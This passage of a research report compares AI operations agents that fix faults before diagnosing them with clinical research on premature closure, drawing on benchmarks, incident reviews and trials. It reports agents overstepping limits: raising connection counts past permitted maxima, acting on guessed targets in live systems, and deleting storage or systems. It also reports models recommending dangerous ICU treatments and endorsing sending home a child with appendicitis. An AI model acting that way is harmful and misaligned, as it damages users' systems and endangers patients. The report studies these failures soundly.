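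Almost all the others (329) failed a safety check, often because the agent had spoiled its own work. In 145 runs, it had moved a maintenance job to a time that was still unsafe. In 38, it had correctly set the number of database connections a service could open, then raised it past the permitted maximum. More generally, runs in which the agent made no further changes after reaching the full solution passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% when it kept making changes. Agents that declared success within two minutes of the last correct action passed in 71.7% of runs, while those that waited ten minutes or more passed in 18.6%.

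Some of the long runs were already in trouble before the extra changes, since an agent that sees a service still failing has good reason to keep working on it, so their worse results don't show that agents should simply stop sooner. Fu and colleagues compared runs on the same task, and those with quick declarations still did better on eleven of the twelve tasks with enough data. This comparison accounts for differences between tasks, but not between runs on one task. The spoiled repairs are better evidence that further changes do harm, because the harmful change itself was recorded.

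More reasoning helped only a little. For the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The uncertainty interval for the gain runs from −4.8 to +13.8 points, so there may be no benefit or a useful one. Muse Spark 1.3, which has six settings, improved more, from 23% to 42%. FixedBench found a similarly small effect on unnecessary edits, though it tested this with only one model.

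### The right service, the wrong remedy

Agents sometimes fail to repair a fault even after diagnosing it correctly. In SREGym, 11 to 32% of the correctly diagnosed runs on the quiet system ended without a successful mitigation. The gap between finding faults and fixing them grows much wider when many faults overlap and there is little time to fix each one. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about sixty faults into an application during one hour. The benchmark called on the agent every two minutes, and the agent had to work out which alerts in a stream belonged together. Most faults overlapped with several others, and each lasted only four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it.

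The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mainly for grouping alerts and locating faults. None repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, and the method that reached that figure was a script that gave a fixed response to each kind of alert and used no language model. Tian and colleagues found that the agents that intervened typically directed more than half of their actions at services with an active fault, but usually applied the wrong remedy. In one run, Claude Code identified a service that was trying to start from a wrongly labelled software version. It tried two configuration changes that didn't work and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It then applied the correct remedy, rolling the service back to its previous version, but the fault had only two minutes left and the repair came too late to count.

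These figures reflect work under time pressure more than repair in general. In short runs with only five faults, each left in place until the end, one of the same agents repaired half of them. Those runs differed in other ways too, and the researchers chose cheaper models, so the lighter load may not fully explain the improvement.

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, studied the choice of remedy more directly, using 302 incidents recorded on a demonstration web shop. When given examples of similar incidents, five language models named both the right service and the right type of fault in 90 to 99.7% of cases. Yet 39.5 to 62.0% of the recovery plans for these correctly diagnosed incidents were invalid by the benchmark's criteria. About two thirds of all invalid plans used the wrong operation, such as restarting a service when the fault lay in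 a traffic rule.

The benchmark's definition of a valid plan probably exaggerates the problem. A plan has to match a list of acceptable answers, including details such as which connection to repair. When Qi and colleagues fed the true diagnosis into a simple fixed rule, only 59.9% of the resulting plans were valid, almost the same as the best model's 60.5%. No model produced a valid plan for faults in DNS, the system that translates service names into network addresses. The researchers report that one model's plans for these faults often left out a required detail. They also carried out that model's plans on a live cluster, but counted a recovery only if the plan had already matched the list, so the experiment can't show how many of the rejected plans would have worked.

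### Guessing what to change

An agent can also act on the wrong thing when it hasn't been asked to diagnose anything. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. For each task, they wrote 32 versions of the instruction, which varied in how precisely they described the task. The system and the correct action stayed the same across these versions, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

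When the instruction named a unique target, agents that acted changed the wrong object in 9.6% of runs. When the instruction was something like "the old one" and several objects fit the description, they did so in 75.1%. In the logs, agents picked a plausible candidate and acted on it without asking which one the user meant. Overall, in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong target or made a change that went too far. Including runs in which the agent did nothing, the range is 27.0 to 46.3%.

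These agents were following vague instructions, so the figures don't measure mistaken diagnoses. But choosing a target because it looks plausible resembles both what SREGym's agents did with the first anomaly they found and the guess about the storage volume in the PocketOS deletion. In both settings the agent could have checked before acting. Ji and colleagues also varied how much damage a mistake could do. The agents acted almost as often when the instruction placed the operation on a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it placed the same operation on a contained one (65.5%).

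## What does medicine know about diagnoses settled too early?

The agents in SREGym that settled on the first plausible anomaly made a mistake that physicians have studied for decades as premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis early without fully considering the alternatives. Premature closure differs from premature fixing because it concerns beliefs rather than actions, so either can occur without the other. But a doctor or agent that has stopped considering alternatives sees little reason to delay the treatment or repair.

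### Four errors, with examples

Anchoring means giving a first impression too much weight when later evidence arrives. In *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, Awanzo and Thompson (2025) give the example of a clinician who mistakes an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, for a heart attack and then fails to revise the diagnosis when other findings conflict with it.

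The same patient, with some invented details, can illustrate two more errors. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to discount the rest. The clinician notes that the pain is in the chest, as in a heart attack, and dismisses a difference in blood pressure between the two arms as a bad reading. In premature closure, the clinician would write down "heart attack" and never order the scan that shows the tear. The consequences can be serious because the anti-clotting drugs that help with many heart attacks can worsen bleeding from a torn aorta.

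Search satisficing is the error of stopping a search once one finding explains something. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) tested junior doctors on cases that included a simulated patient barely conscious after an overdose of a narcotic painkiller. A doctor who finds one fentanyl patch on such a patient's skin and doesn't look for others makes this error. An operations agent that repairs one of two faults and declares the service healthy may be making it too.

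Prakash and colleagues found an association between anchoring and premature closure, but it partly results from how they measured premature closure. One of the two questionnaire items they used to detect it was a tendency to anchor on a salient feature early.

### Finding bias after the fact

Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician, took up the subject in the 1990s after keeping lists of the errors in the department he ran. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he argued that cognitive errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can prevent many of them by learning to monitor their own thinking.

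For *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. They read the records and interviewed the doctors where they could. Ninety of the cases involved injury, and 33 patients died. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the cases, and organisational faults, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the single most common cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

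The researchers inferred these causes afterwards, knowing that each diagnosis had been wrong. Zwaan and colleagues later tested how reliable such judgements are by giving experts in diagnostic error written cases with two equally likely diagnoses. The experts hardly agreed on which biases they saw. They also found about twice as many biases when the last test went against the doctor's diagnosis, although the reasoning up to that point was identical.

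A collection of errors also can't show how often the same habits lead to a correct diagnosis. Prakash and colleagues watched 25 interns in 70 simulated emergencies and recorded premature closure in 78.6% of the sessions and search satisficing in 90%. Yet the interns reached the correct diagnosis in 57 sessions, so at least 42 must have had both premature closure and a correct diagnosis. Doctors, like agents, can reach the right conclusion without enough evidence to justify it.

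Researchers still usually count diagnostic errors in hospitals by reviewing patient records. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 patients in Switzerland and found at least one diagnostic error in 15%. They judged that doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis in 77% of the patients with errors. That finding is more concrete than "bias", but a doctor can fail to consider a disease because of haste or because they don't know enough about it.

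### A misleading detail, early or late

In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of hindsight by introducing the source of error themselves. They gave 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates twelve written cases based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each case had one version with a misleading detail at the beginning, one with it at the end, and one without it. Each student read every case once, with four cases in each version.

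In one case, a 45-year-old lawyer has persistent pain in the upper abdomen. He drinks heavily, his liver has an irregular surface, his ankles are swollen and his liver tests are abnormal. He has cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. His prostate cancer operation five years ago, with no recent check for the cancer's return, is the misleading detail.

The history, the physical examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each one. Students then named the most likely diagnosis, which two experts scored as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0). The experts also counted the wrong answers, such as "recurrent prostate cancer", that matched the misleading detail.

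The timing was meant to separate two explanations of how a misleading detail causes errors. Students should hurry through the rest of the case if they settle on the diagnosis the detail suggests, but slow down if the detail leaves them weighing two competing diagnoses.

| Misleading detail | Accuracy | Errors matching the detail | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 seconds |
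| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 seconds |

Students read about 11% faster when the misleading detail came at the beginning than when it was absent. Putting it at the end did not significantly change their reading time. These results fit premature closure and count against competition, at least when the misleading detail comes early.

Faster reading may not have caused most of the errors, though. A detail at the end produced almost as many matching errors as one at the beginning, although little text was left to skim by then. Accuracy was 0.11 in the early version and 0.17 in the late version, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also compared averages for each version and did not test whether the students who read fastest were the ones who made the errors.

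Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias could also explain the faster reading, since students may have read on only to check their first idea. They also told the students to work as quickly as possible and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have exaggerated the effect. The students scored only 0.27 even without the misleading detail, so many probably lacked the knowledge to solve the cases. Earlier experiments with residents (qualified doctors in specialist training) found similar patterns of accuracy and error.

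### Was it a bias?

In *The stories the data can tell*, a commentary on the experiment, Norman (2026) points out that the students could not have known the detail was misleading and had to treat it as one more piece of clinical evidence. Anyone who reasons correctly about probabilities should think a recurrence more likely after learning that the patient has had cancer.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the argument precise. For two competing diagnoses it reads:

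odds after the detail = odds before the detail × (probability of the detail under the first diagnosis ÷ probability of the detail under the second)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lawyer's other findings favour cirrhosis over cancer by 40 to 1, and that an earlier cancer operation is ten times as likely if the cancer has returned as if he has cirrhosis. The operation then lowers the odds to 4 to 1. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the odds are the same whether the operation comes up first or last. Norman used an AI system to run a Bayesian analysis of the cirrhosis case and reports that it supported his argument.

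In this example, cirrhosis is still the best answer at 4 to 1, so the detail should make a well-informed student less confident without changing the diagnosis. But for a student who knows less about liver disease, the other findings might favour cirrhosis by only 5 to 1. The same detail would then make cancer the better guess, by 2 to 1. A student with weak knowledge can therefore look biased while weighing the evidence correctly. Norman's argument does not explain why students read faster when the detail came first, so premature closure may also play a part.

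### Trials of the remedies

Because researchers disagree about the causes, they also disagree about training. Croskerry recommends cognitive forcing strategies, which are deliberate checks that doctors learn to apply where intuition tends to fail. Corrao and Argano (2022), in *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning*, likewise want medical schools to teach students about biases and monitoring their own thinking, which they say courses often omit.

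Al Essa and colleagues instead emphasise lack of knowledge, especially of the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike. They cite their own group's earlier experiments, in which misleading information did not affect physicians who had that knowledge. Norman also sees little evidence that teaching people to recognise biases reduces errors. The reviewers in Graber and colleagues' study rarely found inadequate knowledge. However, a patient's record may show that the doctor never considered a disease without showing whether the doctor knew which finding would have pointed to it.

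Trials of bias training have had mixed results. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals trained to recognise cognitive errors diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately. The trial used written cases designed to provoke the kinds of error the training covered. Sherbino found that training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases.

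Checklists have worked better when they are about the disease rather than the doctor's thinking. Shimizu and colleagues found that a list of possible diagnoses for the case significantly improved accuracy, while a checklist of questions about bias did not. A list may help because doctors tend to look for evidence about the diseases they have in mind. According to *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, general practitioners who think of several diagnoses early ask their patients more questions. But checklists about disease don't always work. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019), a systematic review, includes two Canadian studies in which checklists improved diagnosis in cardiology and another in which a checklist of symptoms was no better than usual care.

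In deliberate reflection, doctors return to a case, write down which findings fit their diagnosis and which don't, and do the same for the alternatives. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier studies found gains in internal medicine and general practice. But *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) found no benefit from either a short or a long version among 186 students. The habit also may not last without prompting. In *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, residents studied the procedure and explained it on video, but one to three weeks later they diagnosed new cases no more accurately than residents who had only practised on cases.

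Telling doctors to be thorough seems to achieve little. In a 2014 trial by Norman and colleagues, doctors told to be careful and systematic were no more accurate than doctors told to be quick. Reflection directs attention to particular findings, which may be why it sometimes helps when a general warning doesn't.

### Models that have to ask for the evidence

Medical tests for language models usually supply the whole case at once. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) compared this with a format in which the model sees a short introduction and must request the rest. Six models from 2025 ranked a correct diagnosis first in 47 to 69% of cases when given all the information, and in 16 to 35% when they had to request it. The cases came from published reports that the models may have seen in training, which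 could have raised the scores with full information. A language model that classified the failures attributed 348 to poor initial hypotheses, 291 to premature closure and 90 to inadequate investigation.

Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, tested 32 models on 20 invented cases of blood cancer. Each case had three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to the choice of long-term treatment, and the models requested information one item at a time. They obtained 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more information were more accurate (correlation 0.69). As with the timing of coding agents' first edits, this may be because stronger models are better at both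 gathering information and reaching the right answer.

The study also found that of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the last round. This figure may overstate anchoring, because the standard for full marks rose from round to round. A model could correctly change its diagnosis from a bone marrow disorder to the leukaemia it had developed into, but lose marks for leaving out the genetic subtype. About half of the diagnoses that were correct in the first round no longer earned full marks in the last, mostly for this kind of reason. Anchoring also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

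The models' written reasoning showed few signs of these failures. Braitsch and colleagues had another model grade 1,008 reasoning records, and 91% reached the threshold for good clinical reasoning. It found errors such as anchoring or premature closure in only 8.8%, yet average accuracy across all 32 models was 56%. Evidently, a model can reason well from the information it has without having asked for enough.

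Anchoring can also spread from one agent to another. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), Moore, Kim and colleagues had language models play a series of specialists who shared one patient's record. Early notes kept influencing later agents even when new evidence contradicted those notes, and hiding the notes weakened the effect. The researchers used only one invented case, so they showed that this can happen but not how often.

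### Treatment and advice given too soon

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recommend safe treatment in intensive care. Senior physicians, who could see how each stay had turned out, labeled 930 half-hour periods from the records of 94 patients. For each period, they listed which actions would help and which would be dangerous. The models saw only the record up to that point and recommended up to five actions.

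A memory system that tracked each patient's condition made GPT-5.4 more useful but also more dangerous. Compared with a simpler system that retrieved relevant parts of the record, it raised the share of periods with at least one helpful recommendation from 48% to 68%, but it also raised the share of recommendations that matched a dangerous action from 23% to 47%. Many of the dangerous recommendations involved blood pressure drugs, fluids or blood thinners. Shen and colleagues found that the agents tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard set of treatments before ruling out conditions that would make them unsafe. The physicians judged 5% of the actions that hospital staff had actually taken to be potentially harmful, but this is only a rough comparison because they used a separate rating for those actions.

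The same researchers report anchoring, but on weaker evidence. When they removed the part of the memory that stored hypotheses about the patient, Qwen3-235B gave a helpful recommendation in 60% of periods instead of 53%. They conclude that the stored hypotheses had misled the model. But removing the record of trends, of critical events or of the patient's overall course also improved its score, to between 56 and 60%. The problem may have been too much stored material rather than early hypotheses in particular.

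*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) uses the term "premature closure" more broadly, for any answer given when the model should have asked, declined or referred the patient. One test removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and let the models abstain. Five models still chose a wrong option about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged caution reduced this to 48%, and for four of the models it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by only about one point. The task resembles FixedBench, but it doesn't measure premature closure in the medical sense, because the model has nothing further to investigate.

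Their test with patients' questions is more relevant here. When a question lacked important context but contained no sign of danger, the models answered without asking for more information in 73 to 96% of cases. When the question suggested an emergency, they gave an inappropriate direct answer in only 5 to 36%.

A model can follow a user's instructions despite clear signs of danger. In one query, the user described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan, with and without the cautionary prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

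### How far the comparison with people goes

The comparison between doctors and models holds best for behaviour that researchers can count. Like doctors, models sometimes stop gathering information while useful tests remain, keep a wrong first diagnosis and recommend treatment before checking that it is safe. These similarities don't establish a common cause. Al Essa and colleagues' main evidence was that students read faster, but reading speed has no direct equivalent in a language model, which processes every word of its input. Braitsch and colleagues suggest causes more closely tied to how models work, such as poor use of information in the middle of a long input and training on cases that give all the information at the start.

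Lack of knowledge also seems to explain fewer of the models' mistakes than the students'. The students in Al Essa and colleagues' experiment did badly even with the whole case, whereas the models in Chiu and colleagues' experiment did much better once they had it. But a model that can recognise a disease from a complete set of findings may still not know which finding to ask for next, which is harder. For an operations agent, knowledge of what to check next would look like the table of candidate causes for the failed checkouts.

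## When is it right to act before the cause is known?

Engineers who run live services learn to restore service first and look for the cause afterwards, just as a doctor raises a patient's collapsing blood pressure before looking for the reason. Their practice is the strongest objection to telling agents to diagnose first. During an outage, customers can't use the service while engineers investigate. An engineer who undoes last night's release on suspicion is fixing prematurely in the strict sense, because the evidence doesn't yet identify the fault, but may well be doing the right thing.

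### Restoring service first

*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, advises engineers facing a major outage to resist the urge to find the root cause and first make the system work as well as it can. It compares them to novice pilots, whose first duty in an emergency is to fly the airplane.

Engineers have a few standard ways to act before they know the cause. A rollback returns a service to its previous version. It is a good first thing to try because, according to Google Cloud, most production problems come from a change of some kind. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's policy that a team that reasonably suspects its new release should roll it back before investigating. The team could instead write and release a quick correction, but Hilton reports that these have often failed or made things worse. Engineers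 can also shift traffic by sending users' requests away from a broken location to working ones, or shed load by refusing some requests so that the system can handle the rest.

These generic mitigations require the responder to know roughly where the fault is, but not what it is. Google's *Incident Response* illustrates this with an outage that kept European customers from creating new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. About three hours after the first alert, the team traced the failure to a corrupt software image. They thought the corrupt copy was at an outside supplier and began rebuilding their software to fetch the image from somewhere else. It was actually in Google's own storage, and they removed it two hours later. Google later concluded that rolling all images back to a known good state would have ended the outage soon after the team traced it to a corrupt image, but they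 had no convenient tool for that.

Chan and Cooper studied 20 incidents for *Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems* (2020), using written reviews and interviews. They found that on-call engineers always tried to stop the harm before looking for the root cause. In one case, an engineer had traffic sent away from the failing locations and only then used the logs to find the new line of code that was crashing the service. She resolved the urgent problem in less than 20 minutes.

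Mitigations can also fail. During a fifteen-minute YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky way of shedding load and set off a cascading failure, in which overload spreads from one part of a system to the next. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* concludes that the risk of a mitigation should match the severity of the outage. Even a rollback can fail. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database, saw other services begin to fail, and then discovered that their untested rollback procedure didn't work.

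A successful mitigation can also remove the pressure to find the cause. In 2017, a new release made Google Home speakers fetch voice recognition files about 50 times more often than expected. A developer noticed the extra traffic and halted the release. The team found a related bug, raised the limit on requests and resumed the release. Nine days after the halt, speakers began to fail. The team raised the limit again, the complaints stopped, and the release continued although nobody had found the root cause. The release reached every device on a Saturday, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. By Google's count, the team stopped the harm three times, and it should have postponed the release after the first.

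### Eight engineers and a slow sidebar

In *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, Allspaw (2015) reconstructed how engineers at an online marketplace resolved an outage. A summary of the thesis, also titled *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), names the company as Etsy and gives the timeline.

At 1:06 p.m. on 4 December 2014, during the holiday shopping season, people began to report that Etsy's personalised homepage was showing a generic list of popular items. At 1:18 the engineers saw that a request that filled the page's sidebar had become much slower. A minute later they were discussing whether to turn the sidebar off, though they didn't know why the request was slow. They first suspected a module that features shops, then at 1:36 began to suspect one that displays blog posts. One post linked to a shop that had closed. Etsy's cache, which stores answers for reuse, didn't store the resulting error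 messages, so every page view sent a new request for the missing shop. The team unpublished the post and, between 2:00 and 2:15, turned the sidebar back on without the blog module. They left that module off overnight to give themselves time to make the cache store the errors.

The eight engineers did nearly everything to limit the damage and stabilise the site. Twice they released a change without waiting for the automated tests, relying on review by colleagues instead. But they were diagnosing throughout, so "restore first, diagnose later" oversimplifies what they did. They discussed five hypotheses, looked for evidence for or against each one, and watched the system after every corrective action.

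Allspaw studied one outage to identify the engineers' rules of thumb, so the study can't show how well those rules work. The engineers looked first for a recent software change that matched the trouble. If they found none, they widened the search, and they favoured causes that resembled a recent or memorable incident. Favouring familiar causes saves time but makes engineers more likely to anchor on their first guess.

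### Keeping to a failed explanation

Responders who act early also need to notice when the action hasn't worked. *Fixation* is the failure to revise an assessment or a course of action despite opportunities to do so. *Behind Human Error*, a book about how people handle trouble in operating rooms, cockpits and control centres, describes a typical case as one where the first assessment is reasonable given the early evidence, but people then fail to revise it as the situation changes.

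The book summarises three patterns of fixation described by De Keyser and Woods. In "everything but that", people jump between many explanations and actions but never consider the right one. In "this and nothing else", they repeat the same action or check the same readings, often even though they notice that nothing has improved. In "everything is O.K.", they explain away signs of trouble. The second pattern is much like the behaviour of the SREGym agent that kept returning to a memory shortage even though it had mentioned the password command several times.

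Breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh view, so some organisations add a newcomer to the team or have one member criticise the others' assessment. But responders can't start again at every conflicting signal, because many alarms are false and a responder who follows each new signal never gets far with any of them.

One of the book's cases shows that a mistaken belief about the cause can do little harm when the action suits the emergency. During heart surgery, a device that should have controlled the flow of a drug for lowering blood pressure let it run freely. The doctors saw the pressure fall and switched the device off, but the drug kept flowing. Because the device was off, they ruled it out as a cause. They still gave the right drugs to raise the pressure, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. They found the source only when they went to hang another bag of fluid and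 looked at the bags already there.

### Comparing the harm with the delay

None of these works gives a formula for the choice, but a simple one covers much of it. Suppose a responder has a leading explanation, an action that would restore service if the explanation is right, and a test that would show whether it is right. Let *p* be the probability that the explanation is right, *W* the harm of acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* the harm caused by the delay while the test runs.

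A responder who acts at once loses nothing extra if the explanation is right and loses *W* if it is wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*. A responder who tests first always loses *c*, but then takes the right action. Acting at once is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)*W* < *c*

In an invented example, the leading explanation has a 70% chance of being right, and testing it takes ten minutes. If a rollback would waste two minutes when the explanation is wrong (*W* = 2), the expected loss from trying it is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes, so the responder should roll back at once. If a failed rollback leaves the cause unknown, the responder would still have to run the ten-minute test. *W* would then be twelve minutes and the expected loss 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 minutes, which is still less than the ten minutes needed to test first.

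Now suppose the proposed action is to delete a storage volume that would take thirty hours, or 1,800 minutes, to restore. The expected loss is 0.3 × 1,800 = 540 minutes, or nine hours, so the responder should run the test. Deleting at once would be better only if *p* were above about 99.4%. Responders rarely know a probability precisely enough to distinguish 99%, where the expected loss is 18 minutes, from 99.9%, where it is less than two. Running the test is nearly always safer for actions like this.

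An outage's severity affects the choice only in some cases. If *W* is a separate kind of harm, such as lost data, a severe outage makes delay more harmful without changing *W*, which justifies a riskier action. This fits the advice of Walcer and colleagues. But if *W* consists of more minutes of the same outage, as with the rollback, severity multiplies both sides of the inequality and doesn't affect the choice. The numbers can also change while people are deciding. *dear researchers* (2026), a note on why incident response is hard, points out that systems usually degrade rather than fail completely, and that how degraded they are can change very quickly.

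*Behind Human Error* describes a decision about an irreversible action during Apollo 13. After the explosion, the oxygen pressure kept falling, and the flight controllers proposed closing a valve that fed one of the fuel cells. They had already ordered the same for another. Closing both would permanently remove two thirds of the spacecraft's power supply, even if someone later found a way to restore the pressure. Before he agreed, the flight director, Lunney, asked whether the pressure might be levelling off and repeatedly asked whether the controllers were sure. He later called this stalling. The delay was sensible by the inequality, because a few more questions did little harm compared with permanently losing a fuel cell that might still have been usable.

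### When the action is also a test

A reversible action can also serve as a test, although acting and testing are separate options in the inequality. In Google's troubleshooting method, engineers can test a hypothesis either by observing the system or by changing it in a controlled way and watching the result.

The result of a rollback is also evidence about the cause, and Bayes' rule can quantify it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rollback restores service 95% of the time when the release is at fault and 20% of the time when it isn't, since rolling back also restarts the programs. If the service recovers, the chance that the release was at fault rises from 70% to about 92%. If it doesn't recover, the chance falls to about 13%. This is another reason to try the rollback early, but neither result is proof. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Diviner*, which describes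 an investigation agent at Meta, that a failed rollback weakens only the claim that the change was the sole active cause. A second cause may be keeping the service down.

Ordinary tests are imperfect too. If a test exposes a wrong explanation with probability *q* and never rejects a right one, it prevents an expected harm of *q*(1 − *p*)*W* and is worth running when that is more than *c*. For the storage volume, a ten-minute test that catches half of the wrong explanations prevents an expected 270 minutes of harm, so the responder should run it. But an explanation that passes still has an 18% chance of being wrong, and deleting the volume still carries an expected loss of more than five hours, so the responder needs a better test before deleting anything.

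Some apparent tests provide no evidence. A query that times out or covers the wrong hour doesn't show that the symptom is absent. Meta's agent therefore distinguishes a valid empty result from a failed query. In Google's example, an engineer can't reach a database from her own computer because a firewall admits only the application's server, and she might wrongly conclude that the network is broken.

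### Evidence that an action destroys

Restarting a program clears its memory, which may hold the best evidence of what went wrong. For this reason, Google's advice to restore service first includes a reminder to save logs and other evidence. In the inequality, lost evidence counts against acting even when the action succeeds, because the fault may return and the team will know less about it.

Saving the evidence often takes little time. For example, if a program's memory use grows until it crashes every morning, copying the memory to disk first might delay the restart by one minute. Without the copy, the team has to wait for the next crash to learn what filled the memory.

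An action can also confuse the evidence, as in another of Chan and Cooper's cases. While one engineer was investigating timeouts, a second noticed that his own service, which the first engineer's service depended on, was close to its capacity limit. He changed the configuration to add capacity, but misunderstood the tool and removed a server instead. He thought the change was safe and didn't watch its effects closely. The mistake made the outage worse and added a new kind of error to the old ones. The first engineer had to search through several sets of logs before he could connect the new errors with his colleague's change.

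### Retry storms

In a metastable failure, a responder can correctly identify what started the outage, remove it, and see no improvement. The most familiar kind is the retry storm.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a metastable failure with a server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and repeat any request that has gone unanswered for four steps. If a surge creates a queue so long that every request waits more than four steps, the clients send each request at least twice, so at least 60 requests arrive per step even after the surge has ended. That exceeds the server's capacity, some of which is spent on copies of requests it has already answered. The queue grows, the waits get longer, and the clients send still more copies. In the simulation, one surge caused only a brief disruption,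 while another left the system overloaded for good.

If a faulty release caused the surge, rolling it back removes the trigger but doesn't stop the storm. An agent that took the failed rollback as proof that the release was harmless would discard a correct finding. Brooker (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the term "metastable failure" for such outages, as saying that the root cause is the feedback loop that sustains the failure rather than the trigger. A full diagnosis has to cover both the trigger and the loop. Clark and colleagues found that no agent fully diagnosed SREGym's metastable problems.

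Restoring service is easier than repairing the fault. If engineers refuse enough requests, the queue empties, waits become too short to trigger retries and the loop stops. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of those in public incident reports, and engineers directly reduced the load in more than 55% of them. But the next surge can restart the loop. To prevent that, Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest making clients wait longer after each failed attempt, though they prefer having the server answer new requests before repeated ones, which avoids the extra waiting. Engineers must understand the loop to make these changes, and Huang and colleagues warn that code and configuration changes made without that understanding can worsen the failure and lead to new incidents.

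### How much diagnosis an agent needs

All this suggests that an agent needs enough diagnosis to justify the particular change it is about to make, and more when the change is harder to undo. For four common actions, that would mean roughly the following.

| Action | What the agent should establish first | What happens if the explanation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send traffic away from one region | Only that region is failing, and the others have spare capacity | The agent sends the traffic back |
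| Roll back a release | The trouble began after the release, and the old version can still read the data | The agent restores the new version |
| Restart a program | The logs and any useful memory contents are safe | The service returns to its earlier state, or fails to start |
| Delete a storage volume | Which systems use the volume, and whether a tested backup exists | Users wait for the backup, or lose the data |

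The second row's condition about data matters because a release may change the structure of a database. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that can handle both the old and new structures, so that engineers always have a safe version to return to.

By this standard, raising the time limit in the checkout example was acceptable as a stopgap, while deleting the DataTalks.Club systems needed much stronger evidence than the agent had. Ordinary automation can fail in the same way. A Google program for retiring servers received an empty list of machines, treated it as meaning every machine, and triggered disk wipes at small server installations around the world. Engineers diverted traffic and switched off the automation, restoring service within an hour. Rebuilding most of the lost capacity took three days.

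A partial diagnosis can be useful when the available actions are mild. The agent at Meta identified the exact root cause in 45% of scored cases and gave at least a useful direction in 60%. Ghosh and colleagues report that when responders used it, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% shorter. The comparison was observational, so the incidents may have differed in other ways, and people still decided which mitigation to apply. Being able to undo an action also lowers *W*. Clark and colleagues credit the Stratus agent's undo-and-retry mechanism for its mitigation rate, the highest in their experiment.

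Such mechanisms don't help with a deletion that takes thirty hours to reverse, and no agent in SREGym diagnosed faults reliably enough to justify skipping a ten-minute test before acting.

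## Do agents investigate too little or use evidence badly?

Testing before acting helps only if the agent picks a useful test and interprets the result correctly. An agent that names the wrong fault may have stopped investigating too soon, or it may have gathered enough evidence and reasoned badly from it. One way to tell which happened is to give the agent all the evidence at once. If its only problem was stopping too soon, it should now find the fault.

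The medical models in Chiu and colleagues' experiment did much better once they had the whole case, which suggests that agents investigate too little. Studies of cloud failures and artificial gene networks mostly suggest that agents use evidence badly.

### Cloud failures with every alert in view

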